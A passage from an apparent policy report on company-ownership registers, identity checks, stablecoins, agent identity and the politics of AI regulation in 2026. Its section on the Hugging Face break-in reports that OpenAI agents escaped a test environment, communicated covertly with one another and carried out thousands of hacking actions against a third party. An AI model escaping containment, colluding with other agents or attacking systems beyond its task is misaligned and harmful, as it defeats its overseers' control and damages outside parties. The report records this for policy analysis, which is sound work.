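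On 11 August 2026 FinCEN announced a final rule that made these exemptions permanent, and the rule took effect three days later. It went slightly further than the interim version by no longer requiring foreign companies to name the American lawyer or agent who registered them, or Americans with a FinCEN identification number to keep their details current.

FinCEN also promised to delete the information Americans had already filed. Before the interim rule, it had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies, according to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026). It plans to go through the database once and delete information about anyone it reasonably believes to be American, for example because their record is linked to an American passport or driver's licence. Information that arrives after 10 February 2027 will stay. FinCEN has asked the National Archives for authority to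 dispose of the reports. The public comment period ended on 30 November 2026, and the Archives had not announced a decision by 1 December.

### Treasury's reasons

The Act lets the Treasury Secretary exempt a class of companies if collecting their information would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful for national security, intelligence or law enforcement. Treasury therefore had to show both that companies disliked the register of domestic owners and that the register had little value.

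Cost was the most prominent argument for ending beneficial ownership reporting. FinCEN expected the change to save companies about $9 billion a year, according to PPC Land's *FinCEN drops US ownership filings cutting 9bn a year in compliance costs* (2026), although a simple company needed only about 90 minutes for its first report. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the rule would relieve millions of law-abiding owners without compromising national security. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairman Smith* (2026) made a similar case for family firms.

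On usefulness, FinCEN argued that companies formed abroad pose a greater danger than domestic ones. It cited the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, which found that most of the shell-company cases it had analysed involved a foreign corporation. For domestic companies, FinCEN noted that banks still have to ask corporate customers who owns them.

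Privacy was the main argument for deleting the old reports. FinCEN reasoned that it should not keep sensitive information it would no longer collect, especially when many of the people concerned had asked it to erase their records. A database of 15 million filings is an attractive target for hackers, so the argument has some merit even if the exemption was a mistake.

### What the critics say

Bank checks don't fully replace a federal register of company owners. Under American rules, a bank may generally accept a corporate customer's own statement of who its owners are, unless the bank knows of facts that make the statement doubtful. The bank has to verify that the people named exist, but not that they own the company. The federal register would have given it something to compare the statement with. A company with no American bank account avoids this check, and an investigator has to know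 which bank holds a company's record before asking for it.

The argument about foreign companies also has a gap, because a foreigner can form an American company. Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?* gives the example of a Spanish firm that has registered to do business in the United States and must report its owners. If the firm forms an American subsidiary, moves its American operations there and withdraws its own registration, neither company has to report its owners, even though they are the same people as before.

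*Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, similarly found that the exemption covered over 99% of the entities that previously had to report. State filings did not fill the gap because they vary widely and often name managers rather than owners. GAO recommended that Treasury identify ways to address the resulting risks, but Treasury disagreed.

Opposition to the rule comes from both parties. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, said it undermined the clear intent of the law, according to MLex's *US senators condemn new beneficial ownership rule* (2026). The FACT Coalition's *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury's Rule Rolling Back Protections* quotes the head of the National District Attorneys Association and a policy adviser at CPAC, a conservative organisation, who both say the exemption hampers police and prosecutors.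 Transparency International U.S.'s *Treasury Rule Enables Drug Cartels and Corrupt Officials to Launder Money* (2026) cites a drug-trafficking organisation that used front companies in Massachusetts to receive and redistribute fentanyl.

These examples show that criminals use American companies, but not how many of those criminals the register would have caught. FATF's assessors noted that FinCEN had no checks on the information companies submitted, so a criminal could have entered a false name. He would, however, have risked a penalty and left a statement that a bank or an investigator might later find inconsistent. The register collected domestic reports for only about 14 months, partly under court orders, which is too short to measure its value.

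The critics have a better case on the law. The Act lists narrow exemptions, some of which cover only a few dozen organisations, and Treasury used its power to add exemptions to excuse nearly everyone. On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn both rules and stop the deletion. They call the exemption a repeal by rulemaking, whereas Treasury says the law lets the Secretary exempt classes of entities (Dispute Index, *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports*, 2026). Oregon's attorney general, who leads the suit with Illinois's, says the exemption also hurts state investigators who need to trace money (Nguyen, *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats*, 2026).

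But in other states, more than two dozen Republican attorneys general have asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to the Act itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026). They argue that the power to regulate corporations belongs to the states. A federal appeals court upheld the Act in December 2025.

The Act is still law for now, so a court or a later administration could restore domestic reporting. Deleting the reports already filed would slow that down, because 15 million companies would have to file again. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, it is unclear whether FinCEN has started deleting them.

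### What an American company still has to prove

The three enzyme founders do not have to file anything with FinCEN. If they had formed their company in Spain and registered it in Delaware, they would have to file within 30 days and name any owner who is not American. A foreign company with only American owners must still file, but it does not have to name them. FinCEN now expects about 11,700 companies a year to file, though it once expected tens of millions.

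The founders still have to tell the bank who owns the company, but FinCEN has narrowed this duty as well. Under an order of 13 February 2026, a bank need only check a corporate customer's owners when the customer opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on earlier information, or when the bank's own risk assessment calls for it. Until then, banks had to repeat the check for each new account. The founders must still go through it for their first account, but the order can spare them a repeat when they open more.

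Large online platforms, by contrast, have tightened identity checks. According to PPC Land, Google extended its checks on financial advertisers to 24 more European countries in June 2026, bringing the total to 42. Meta matches organisations against trusted records or asks for a certificate of incorporation. But a certificate usually names an address and an agent, not the shareholder. If a banned fraudulent advertiser returns with a new company, the platform has to recognise him from his payment card or behaviour. An ownership register could have linked him to both companies directly, but the American one was never open to platforms.

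In March 2024, FATF raised the American rating on the transparency of companies from non-compliant to largely compliant, according to its *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024). Its new evaluation, published on 1 December 2026, lowered the rating to partially compliant. It also rated the practical effectiveness of American ownership transparency as low, the same grade as in 2016.

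FATF otherwise called the American system mature and highly capable, and gave it one of the top two grades on nine of eleven measures of effectiveness. The other low grade was for supervision outside the financial sector, because lawyers, accountants and the agents who set up companies have no comprehensive anti-money-laundering duties. An American who wants to hide behind a company can therefore often hire a professional who does not have to ask who she is.

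The United States now has three years to complete a list of recommended changes, including ending the exemption for American owners. FATF is monitoring it more closely, under a process called enhanced follow-up, but has not put it on the "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses. Being on that list can make foreign banks more cautious about a country's customers.

### Britain asks directors to prove they exist

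British companies have had to publish their main owners since 2016, but for years nobody checked the identity of the people filing. Anyone could register a company at Companies House, the national register, under a stolen or invented name, so the public record looked authoritative but contained a lot of false information.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House powers, from March 2024, to question, reject and remove suspicious information. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before they take up the role. The duty to verify also applies to people with significant control, broadly those who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes.

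A director can verify her identity online with a passport or driving licence and a picture of her face, or go through an authorised firm such as an accountant. She then receives a personal code to use for every company she directs, which makes it easier to see when one person is behind many companies. A fraudster with forty companies would need forty codes or would have to explain why one code appears forty times.

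Anyone who acts as a director without verifying their identity commits an offence, and Companies House can also impose civil penalties. Its plan gave existing directors a year, until 18 November 2026, to verify alongside their company's annual filing, so full enforcement against them starts only after that date. Companies House expected six to seven million people to verify. That is too many for it to investigate everyone who is late, so it has to rely on automated checks, reminders and penalties.

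Verification shows that a director is a real person, but not that she is honest or makes the decisions. A criminal can still pay somebody with a valid passport to become a director, and field tests have found that firms that set up companies often skip identity checks they are supposed to make. Even so, British rules now require more than a Delaware registrar does, and investigators can at least question a paid stand-in.

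### The European Union's rulebook and wallet

The EU has had anti-money-laundering rules for decades, but mostly as directives, which each country wrote into its own law in its own way. From 10 July 2027, a regulation will apply directly in all member states. It covers more businesses, including nearly all crypto-asset firms and traders in luxury goods, and bans businesses from accepting more than €10,000 in cash for a purchase.

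Under the regulation, a beneficial owner is generally someone who owns at least 25% of a company or controls it by other means. The European Commission is to set a lower threshold, normally no higher than 15%, for riskier types of company. Crypto-asset firms may not offer anonymous accounts or accounts for coins designed to hide who is paying whom.

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt began work in July 2025. From 2028 it will directly supervise around 40 of the riskiest cross-border financial groups. National supervisors will continue to oversee the rest, including the banks that most small businesses use, under European rules.

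European law also treats privacy differently from FinCEN. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened ownership registers to the whole public, because it interfered too much with the owners' private lives. Authorities and banks kept access, and new rules extended it to journalists, campaigners and others with a legitimate interest. FinCEN went much further, relying on privacy to delete records that the public could never see.

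A 2024 EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that holds official credentials and lets its user share one fact, such as being over 18, without handing over a whole identity card. Use is voluntary and free for individuals. Banks and other services required to use strong customer authentication will have to accept the wallet from around the end of 2027.

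This could make identity checks both stricter and easier for a legitimate founder. A cryptographic credential from the state is harder to fake than a photograph of a passport, and she can present it in seconds. People who cannot or will not use a wallet should still have other ways to prove their identity, because the law forbids services from penalising them. But banks may grow more suspicious of older forms of identification as AI gets better at imitating them.

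### China's network identity

China already required internet users to register under their real names. Its 2017 Cybersecurity Law made network operators verify the identity of people using services such as messaging and posting. Each platform therefore collected users' names and identity-card numbers and had to keep them safe.

Under measures that took effect on 15 July 2025, people can instead apply to a national service backed by the Ministry of Public Security. The service issues a "network number", a string of letters and digits that does not reveal the holder's name, and a matching digital certificate. When a user logs in to a participating platform, the service confirms that they are verified. The platform generally receives only this confirmation and may not demand the underlying details unless the law requires them or the user agrees.

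Officials say the scheme protects personal information from companies that collect too much of it, and its use is officially voluntary. Commercial platforms may learn less about their users under the scheme, but the state could learn more because its own service handles checks for many platforms.

The measures require stronger proof of identity from the same people who already had to identify themselves online. If each account depends on an identity the police have verified, a group cannot open a thousand accounts under invented names, but it can still buy or rent accounts from real people.

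### American banks and stablecoins

American regulators have mostly eased the rules for banks. In June 2025 they let banks obtain a customer's taxpayer number from a third party instead of from the customer. That October they told banks they did not have to document every decision against filing a suspicious activity report. They also delayed new anti-money-laundering duties for investment advisers, which were due to begin in 2026, until 2028.

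The larger change, which is not yet final, would have banks concentrate on higher-risk customers. FinCEN and three banking regulators proposed it in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve issued a matching proposal in July. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the Federal Reserve would focus its supervision on "significant or systemic" failures and give less attention to isolated or technical ones.

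The proposals could weaken this gate, depending on how banks respond. Examiners have often punished missing paperwork, so a bank could satisfy them with complete files and still miss real criminals. Under the proposals, a bank could spend more of its time on dangerous customers or do less checking overall. FinCEN justified ending the ownership register partly by citing banks' checks, so weaker checks would also weaken its case for the exemption. The law requires FinCEN to revise its rule on banks' checks of company owners, and the revisions will show how much weight it gives that argument.

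The US government is extending identity checks mainly to stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 subjects American issuers to the same basic law against money laundering as banks, including a duty to identify their customers. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

The difficulty is deciding who the customer is. A stablecoin issuer may sell a million tokens to an exchange, which sells some to a trader, who sends them to a supplier's wallet. The issuer knows the exchange but has never dealt with the supplier. If the supplier then asks the issuer to redeem the tokens for dollars, the supplier may become its customer at that point. PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026) reported in late August that federal regulators still had to decide which of these relationships require a check,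 and when. How far an issuer could rely on checks a bank had already made was also unresolved.

Whether identity checks cover payments between token holders matters for small groups that use AI agents, because software can operate a wallet without a bank account. A rule that covers only a token's first sale and final redemption would leave the payments in between unchecked if users hold their own wallets instead of using an exchange's. A group that can pay its suppliers in tokens might rarely need to redeem them. But most businesses eventually need ordinary money for rent, wages or taxes, and somebody will then ask who they are.

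Internationally, FATF treats AI mainly as a threat to existing checks and a tool for improving them. A review it published in December 2025 warned that deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images, voices or videos) can help criminals pass remote identity checks, and described AI tools that help banks detect fraud. FATF has also tightened its standard on the information that must accompany cross-border payments, and in June 2026 it opened a consultation on guidance for applying that standard (FATF, 2026). Its standards still call for identifying the people behind an account or payment, and none of them makes an AI agent's identity a condition of service.

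### Does anyone have to identify an AI agent?

No government yet appears to require disclosure of which AI system someone is dealing with and whose it is, though some laws come close. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. Under that rule, a bank clerk would know that she is talking to a machine, but not which one or whose it is.

Zhuoqun Bian, the president of Ant Digital Technologies, told a forum in September that financial firms will need "Know Your Agent" checks (Gordon, 2026, *‘Know your agent’*). Technical standards for recognising agents are developing quickly. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but they cannot establish who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

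Companies are trying to close part of this gap themselves. On 6 September 2026 Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced a common framework that would let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise trusted agents across one another's systems. They will work through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank. The central bank's involvement gives the project some official backing, but no law requires a merchant in Singapore to refuse an agent that lacks the credential.

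In *‘Know Your Agent’ will be the new rule of the AI age* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist John Thornhill predicts that every individual and business will have to know its agents. Businesses may impose this requirement before the law does. If the big card networks refuse unknown agents, a small developer will need their approval to take part in much of online trade, even though no legislature has voted for it.

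Estonia has announced identities for AI agents, which makes it the test case for a state scheme. It is a natural place to try them because Estonians have used state-issued digital identities for more than two decades, and their digital signatures have the same legal force as handwritten ones. Since 2014 the country has also issued digital identities to foreigners who have never lived there, so they can set up and run Estonian companies online. An agent identity could extend that system by recording which person or company the agent acts for.

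The announced Estonian identity for AI agents would become a gate only if a public rule required banks, registrars or other gatekeepers to refuse agents without an identity. The rule would also need to set out who is responsible for an agent and what happens if that person lends the credential to somebody else. Until then, dishonest users could run agents without an Estonian identity, even if honest users might want one so that others would trust their agents.

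A bank that properly identifies its human customer may not need a separate identity for every agent, because it can hold the customer responsible for whatever her software does with the account. This works less well when a transaction passes through several agents belonging to different people, or when an agent approaches the bank before any human has become a customer. The case for a public rule is strongest in these situations. But the United States has stopped recording who owns domestic companies, which makes such a rule harder to apply, because an agent's credential may name a company as the responsible party and the bank still has to find out who is behind it.

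### Direction of the main measures

| Jurisdiction | Gate | Direction | Date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Register of company owners | Looser | Interim rule March 2025, final rule August 2026 | Cut costs for small businesses, protect privacy |
| United States | Bank checks on company owners | Looser | February 2026 | Reduce repeated checks and follow risk |
| United States | Bank anti-money-laundering programmes | Looser on minor failings, if adopted | Proposed April and July 2026 | Concentrate on higher-risk customers |
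| United States | Customer identification for stablecoins | Tighter, with details undecided | Act of July 2025, in effect by January 2027 | Apply anti-money-laundering duties to issuers |
| United Kingdom | Identity of directors and main owners | Tighter | Compulsory from November 2025 | Stop false identities and make the register reliable |
| European Union | Customer and ownership checks | Tighter | Applies from July 2027 | Replace differing national rules with one rulebook |
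| European Union | Digital identity wallet | Stronger proof, voluntary for users | Due by the end of 2026 | Secure identification across borders, with user control of data |
| China | National network identity | Stronger proof, officially voluntary | July 2025 | Protect personal information |

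## Political will: who demands tighter gates and who resists

In 2026 the US administration tightened its control over a few AI developers while loosening its checks on ordinary companies and bank customers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played a large part in both. The administration's will to tighten gates therefore varies by gate, depending on which officials want a rule and who is pressing them to drop it.

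### Adopting, funding and keeping a rule

*Political will* is the readiness of people in office to adopt a rule, pay for it and keep it when opponents push back. Post, Raile and Raile (2010), in *Defining Political Will*, require that enough decision-makers intend to support a particular measure and that their support be committed. They concede that commitment is hard to establish, so observers have to infer it from officials' signals and the constraints they face. Transparency International's *What is political will?* quotes a definition that also requires leaders to sustain the costs of their actions over time.

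Whether a government funds a measure and keeps it going is easier to observe than whether its support is sincere. Congress adopted the US register of company owners in January 2021, but there was not enough political will to keep it working, and four years later Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies.

Public opinion is separate from political will. Officials can go years without proposing a rule that voters want, and they can adopt one that most voters have never heard of.

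Capacity is harder to separate from will, especially where money is involved. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called for adequate resources for the federal body that tests frontier models. *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body* (Whitford, 2026) reports that a White House official agreed the team could use more but said hiring was difficult. An empty post reflects a lack of will if Congress refuses to fund it, but a lack of capacity if the money is there and no qualified person takes the job. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Obernolte has negotiated a draft bill with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would authorise $100 million a year for the testing body. If the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

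"Lack of political will" can also become a label for any failure. For example, three agencies may all want a rule, but each may wait for another to pay for it. An explanation of when officials act has to account for their incentives, and two theories from political science help with this.

### Who pays, who gains and when rules pass

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson classifies measures by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. People with a lot at stake organise, while people who would each gain or lose a little usually do not.

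| Who pays | Who gains | Wilson's term | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Those who pay resist, and usually win unless somebody rouses the public |
| Many | A few | Client politics | The measure passes quietly |
| A few | A different few | Interest-group politics | Organised rivals fight and bargain |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | The outcome depends on whether leaders think the measure is worth it |

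Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001) gives the examples of rivers and harbours projects, which benefit particular places at every taxpayer's expense, and closing loopholes, which benefits taxpayers in general at the expense of those who used them.

A licence for frontier models would impose its costs on a few rich developers and spread its benefits over everyone, a pattern for which Wilson's scheme predicts fierce resistance. In 2026, however, the developers disagreed with one another, and Anthropic spent money to support stronger safeguards, so the contest also had elements of what Wilson calls interest-group politics.

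The ownership register fits the majoritarian type better. Millions of companies had to spend an hour or two on a form, and the people who benefited would never learn that the register had spared them a fraud. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, points out that Wilson classifies policy changes by how they shift costs and benefits. Repealing the register gave every owner a small, visible saving, while the losses were spread thinly among victims nobody could identify in advance. Prosecutors, some banks and anti-corruption groups defended the register, but none of them stood to lose much from its repeal.

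The three enzyme founders are in a weak position under this scheme. A stricter bank check might delay them by two weeks, which matters to them but is hardly enough to make them start a lobby. People in their position will probably get relief only when an organised group, such as established small businesses, wants the same thing.

John Kingdon argues in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposals and political moods mostly develop separately. Specialists may work on a proposal for years before any official needs it. A shock can bring the three together and open a *policy window*, in which a rule that could not have passed a month earlier can pass. The window closes when attention moves on or when officials seem to have dealt with the problem.

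If Kingdon is right, we should expect rules to follow shocks more closely than they follow opinion, and hurried officials to use whatever tool is ready, even if it fits badly. Two shocks in 2026 allow a rough test.

### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws, and first gave access to about 50 organisations. Before the announcement, according to Bullock, the White House had spent months dismissing AI security risks and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

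The announcement changed minds in both parties. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) recounts that Bessent warned Wall Street about such models. In *Locked Down* (August 2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht traces Bessent's involvement to small banks that feared cyberattacks. Some officials began to discuss licensing AI models before release. In Congress, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to join in return for federal safety rules.

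Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model before other partners received it, but the order he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) describes the cut as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

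Both theories fit this case fairly well. A few companies with a lot to lose reached the president and got the review period cut by two thirds, as Wilson would predict. But they delayed the signing by only 12 days, which suggests that the window was still open.

Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models. Bullock describes a government that was caught by surprise and rushed to find powers it could use, none of them designed for frontier AI. Export control was already available. The order went much further than the industry had feared in May.

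### The break-in at Hugging Face

Mythos had alarmed officials because of what it could do. Then, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from the test environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. The agents carried out more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Hugging Face analysis reported in the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). The evaluation group METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack.

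OpenAI reportedly did not know about the attack until Hugging Face published a post on 16 July about an "autonomous AI agent". On 21 July, OpenAI confirmed its part, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

Within days, two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, proposed a "kill switch" bill that would have the Commerce Department accredit auditors and would create a position there to oversee AI security. The White House did less. An official said only that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, knew of OpenAI's disclosure and was monitoring the situation, according to a news report on the website of Lieu's office.

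Finding out what had happened was difficult too. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked OpenAI to publish its logs and answer detailed questions by 24 August. OpenAI replied a week late and did not release the logs. Rep. Casar called the answer insufficient in a follow-up letter, but such letters cannot compel a company to act. State laws would not have helped much. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* notes that even when those laws require a report, the company has to provide little more than a summary.

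President Trump's main response came on 29 September, when he and the heads or founders of several large AI companies signed an accord to "self-police" after lunch at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that, according to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. That day he said of stricter rules, "we can't stifle it" (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*).

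On 3 December the companies and the chairs of Trump's AI task force set deadlines for four of the goals in the accord, which remains non-binding. The companies are to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

The bigger shock did not produce the stricter rules here. Mythos, which had attacked nobody, led to an executive order and a compulsory licence, while a real break-in led to promises. One possible reason is that officials could already point to the June order when asked what they were doing about AI. The accord gave them a second answer five weeks before the midterm elections, and in Kingdon's terms a voluntary agreement can close a policy window as effectively as a law.

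### What Americans told pollsters

Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI before either shock. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more, only six points higher than in December 2025, and 12% wanted less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. According to the centre's topline report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the survey covered 1,320 adults and ran from 16 June to 19 July, so it ended before OpenAI confirmed its part in the break-in.

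In late September, a national AP-NORC poll asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly and a quarter said the pace was about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both parties chose "too quickly" (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans).

In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, 91% said it was "very" or "somewhat" important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 81% put safety before innovation (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). But 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and it is unclear whether they would give up guardrails or staying ahead if they had to choose.

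These questions make it easy to support guardrails because they don't mention the trade-offs. A respondent who wants "more regulation" may also mean protection for jobs, for children or for the local electricity supply. The support is less useful to politicians than its size suggests. Navigator found that AI still ranks behind inflation and the economy. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, so neither party can expect to win many votes by campaigning on it.

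Voters acted most decisively on data centres. Quinnipiac found that 72% would oppose a new one in their community, up from 65% in March. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. The costs of a data centre fall on identifiable neighbours, who blame it for their electricity bills, so under Wilson's scheme we would expect organised resistance there first.

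Quinnipiac's respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humanity, a finding closer to the subject of small groups. But the questions that pollsters reported were about AI and the companies that make it, so the polls do not show whether someone who fears AI-assisted fraud would favour stricter checks on new companies and bank accounts or object to the extra paperwork.

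### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic itself gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the money did not go to elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

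AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. More than $21 million of it went to a single Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's supporters did not get an opponent of regulation.

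After the primaries, the networks became cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest sum was the $4.8 million that two groups linked to Leading the Future spent supporting South Carolina's Republican Senate candidate, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost, as did most of the Republicans either network backed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

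Money may still influence members who fear being targeted as Bores was, and nobody can count the bills they decided not to sponsor. But private access seems to have achieved more than advertising. A few calls to the president in May reportedly helped cut 60 days from the government's review of new models.

### Do controls accumulate?

Leicht expects the state to win eventually, whatever the lobbyists do. He doesn't much like the prospect. He would accept more misuse in exchange for wider access, and he worries about intelligence agencies taking decisions that outsiders cannot examine. His argument has four steps:

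1. States do not tolerate rivals to their monopoly on force, and powerful AI in private hands threatens to become one.
2. Unlike some earlier technologies, AI depends on infrastructure that states can reach.
3. When officials overreach, critics force them to retreat, but only part of the way.
4. Each episode therefore leaves some control behind, and the controls accumulate.

The historical claim about force is broadly right, since modern states did disarm private armies and take control of tanks and missiles. But the monopoly has always had exceptions, such as the hundreds of millions of guns that the United States lets civilians own. The August framework for testing frontier models exempted open-weight models, although Leicht expects today's most dangerous capabilities to reach consumer hardware through them. He could reply that officials will change their minds after the first serious attack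 with an open model. That is plausible, but so far they have tolerated these exceptions. The premise also covers only actors who could plausibly threaten the state, which excludes a three-person enzyme company.

Leicht's argument about infrastructure is persuasive for closed models. A developer needs chips, data centres and enormous investment, and Anthropic withdrew its models on the evening the government told it to. He contrasts this with the Crypto Wars, the American government's failed attempts in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption, which anyone could copy. Open-weight models are more like encryption once downloaded. Leicht thinks the state could still control chips and use advanced AI to watch for others developing their own, but that would require far more surveillance than any 2026 measure.

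Company registries and banks are another test of the infrastructure premise. A state can reach them at least as easily as any technology, because a company exists only through the law and a bank operates under a charter. These gates would be the tightest of all if reach were enough to produce control, but the United States stopped requiring its own companies to report their owners.

The summer's events fit the claim about partial retreats well. Commerce lifted its licence requirement after 18 days, but Anthropic's promises of early access and joint testing remained in place. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that even the weakened June order creates the benchmark that a mandatory licensing system would need.

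Other retreats have been complete or nearly so. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office, and his administration abandoned Biden's export rule for model weights. The ownership register is a harder case for Leicht because it was much more firmly established than any executive order. Congress had required it by law and millions of domestic companies had filed, but Treasury stopped enforcing it. An appeals court upheld the Act in December 2025, but Treasury still made the exemption permanent and plans to delete the filings.

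Leicht could fairly reply that his ratchet depends on repeated security shocks, and that nothing like Mythos ever frightened officials into defending the register. He could also say that Biden's order came back in a stronger form within 18 months. But both replies narrow his theory, because controls would then accumulate only while frightening events kept happening in the same field. A long quiet period or a change of administration could undo the controls.

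Since June, federal officials have gained mostly access and influence. They can see new models early, help choose who gets them and pressure companies that hesitate. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Federal legal duties have hardly grown. The next president could drop the arrangement without asking Congress, or could use it far more aggressively, so Leicht wants modest legislation soon and a larger role for independent evaluators.

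### Does the alarm reach the registry and the bank?

The three founders deal with the state mostly when they register, open an account and pay people. So far, fear of AI models has not made those steps stricter in the United States.

In the month that Anthropic announced Mythos, FinCEN and three banking regulators proposed to let banks concentrate on higher-risk customers. Three weeks after OpenAI confirmed its part in the break-in, Treasury made the exemption for American company owners permanent. Bessent, who had warned banks about Mythos, praised the change as relief for law-abiding owners. He may have seen no conflict, because he had warned about software that finds holes in a bank's systems, and a fraudster with good paperwork can open an account without breaking in.

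The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws that include those on identity-document fraud and wire fraud. A&O Shearman notes that this creates no new powers or crimes. It also applies after the offence, so it places no new requirements on registrars or banks before they accept a customer.

The shocks of 2026 probably explain little of the new DNA screening policy. The White House published it in November, after both shocks, and people who worry about AI often worry about biological weapons too. But Trump had ordered the replacement of the old policy in May 2025, almost a year before Mythos.

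Britain and the European Union found the political will to tighten identity checks, but for reasons older than concern about AI. Britain acted against false names in its company register, and the EU acted against money laundering. Both passed their main laws before 2025. This suggests that support for these gates comes from financial scandals and the officials who investigate them, and may not require alarm about AI.

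Kingdon's theory helps explain why the American debates on AI and company ownership stayed separate. When Mythos appeared, the people who understood AI policy had proposals ready for testing, auditing and restricting models. Treasury also had a proposal ready, which was to collect less information about company owners. A large fraud in which a few people used AI agents to run hundreds of American shell companies could join the two debates. Treasury could then restore domestic reporting without waiting for Congress.

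## Competition between states

A government that wants a strict gate may still hesitate because another government has a looser one. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said the "biggest risk" for the United States in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). An official who believes that will be wary of any check that slows American developers or their customers.

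*Regulatory competition* means that states adjust their rules to attract or keep activity that could move elsewhere. The argument that it will loosen the gates on AI-empowered actors has four premises:

1. The activity can move. A founder can register her company in another country, and a developer can rent computers there.
2. Strictness drives it away, because the checks cost enough in money, delay or refusals to make moving worthwhile.
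3. Governments care more about keeping the activity than about the harm a stricter gate would prevent.
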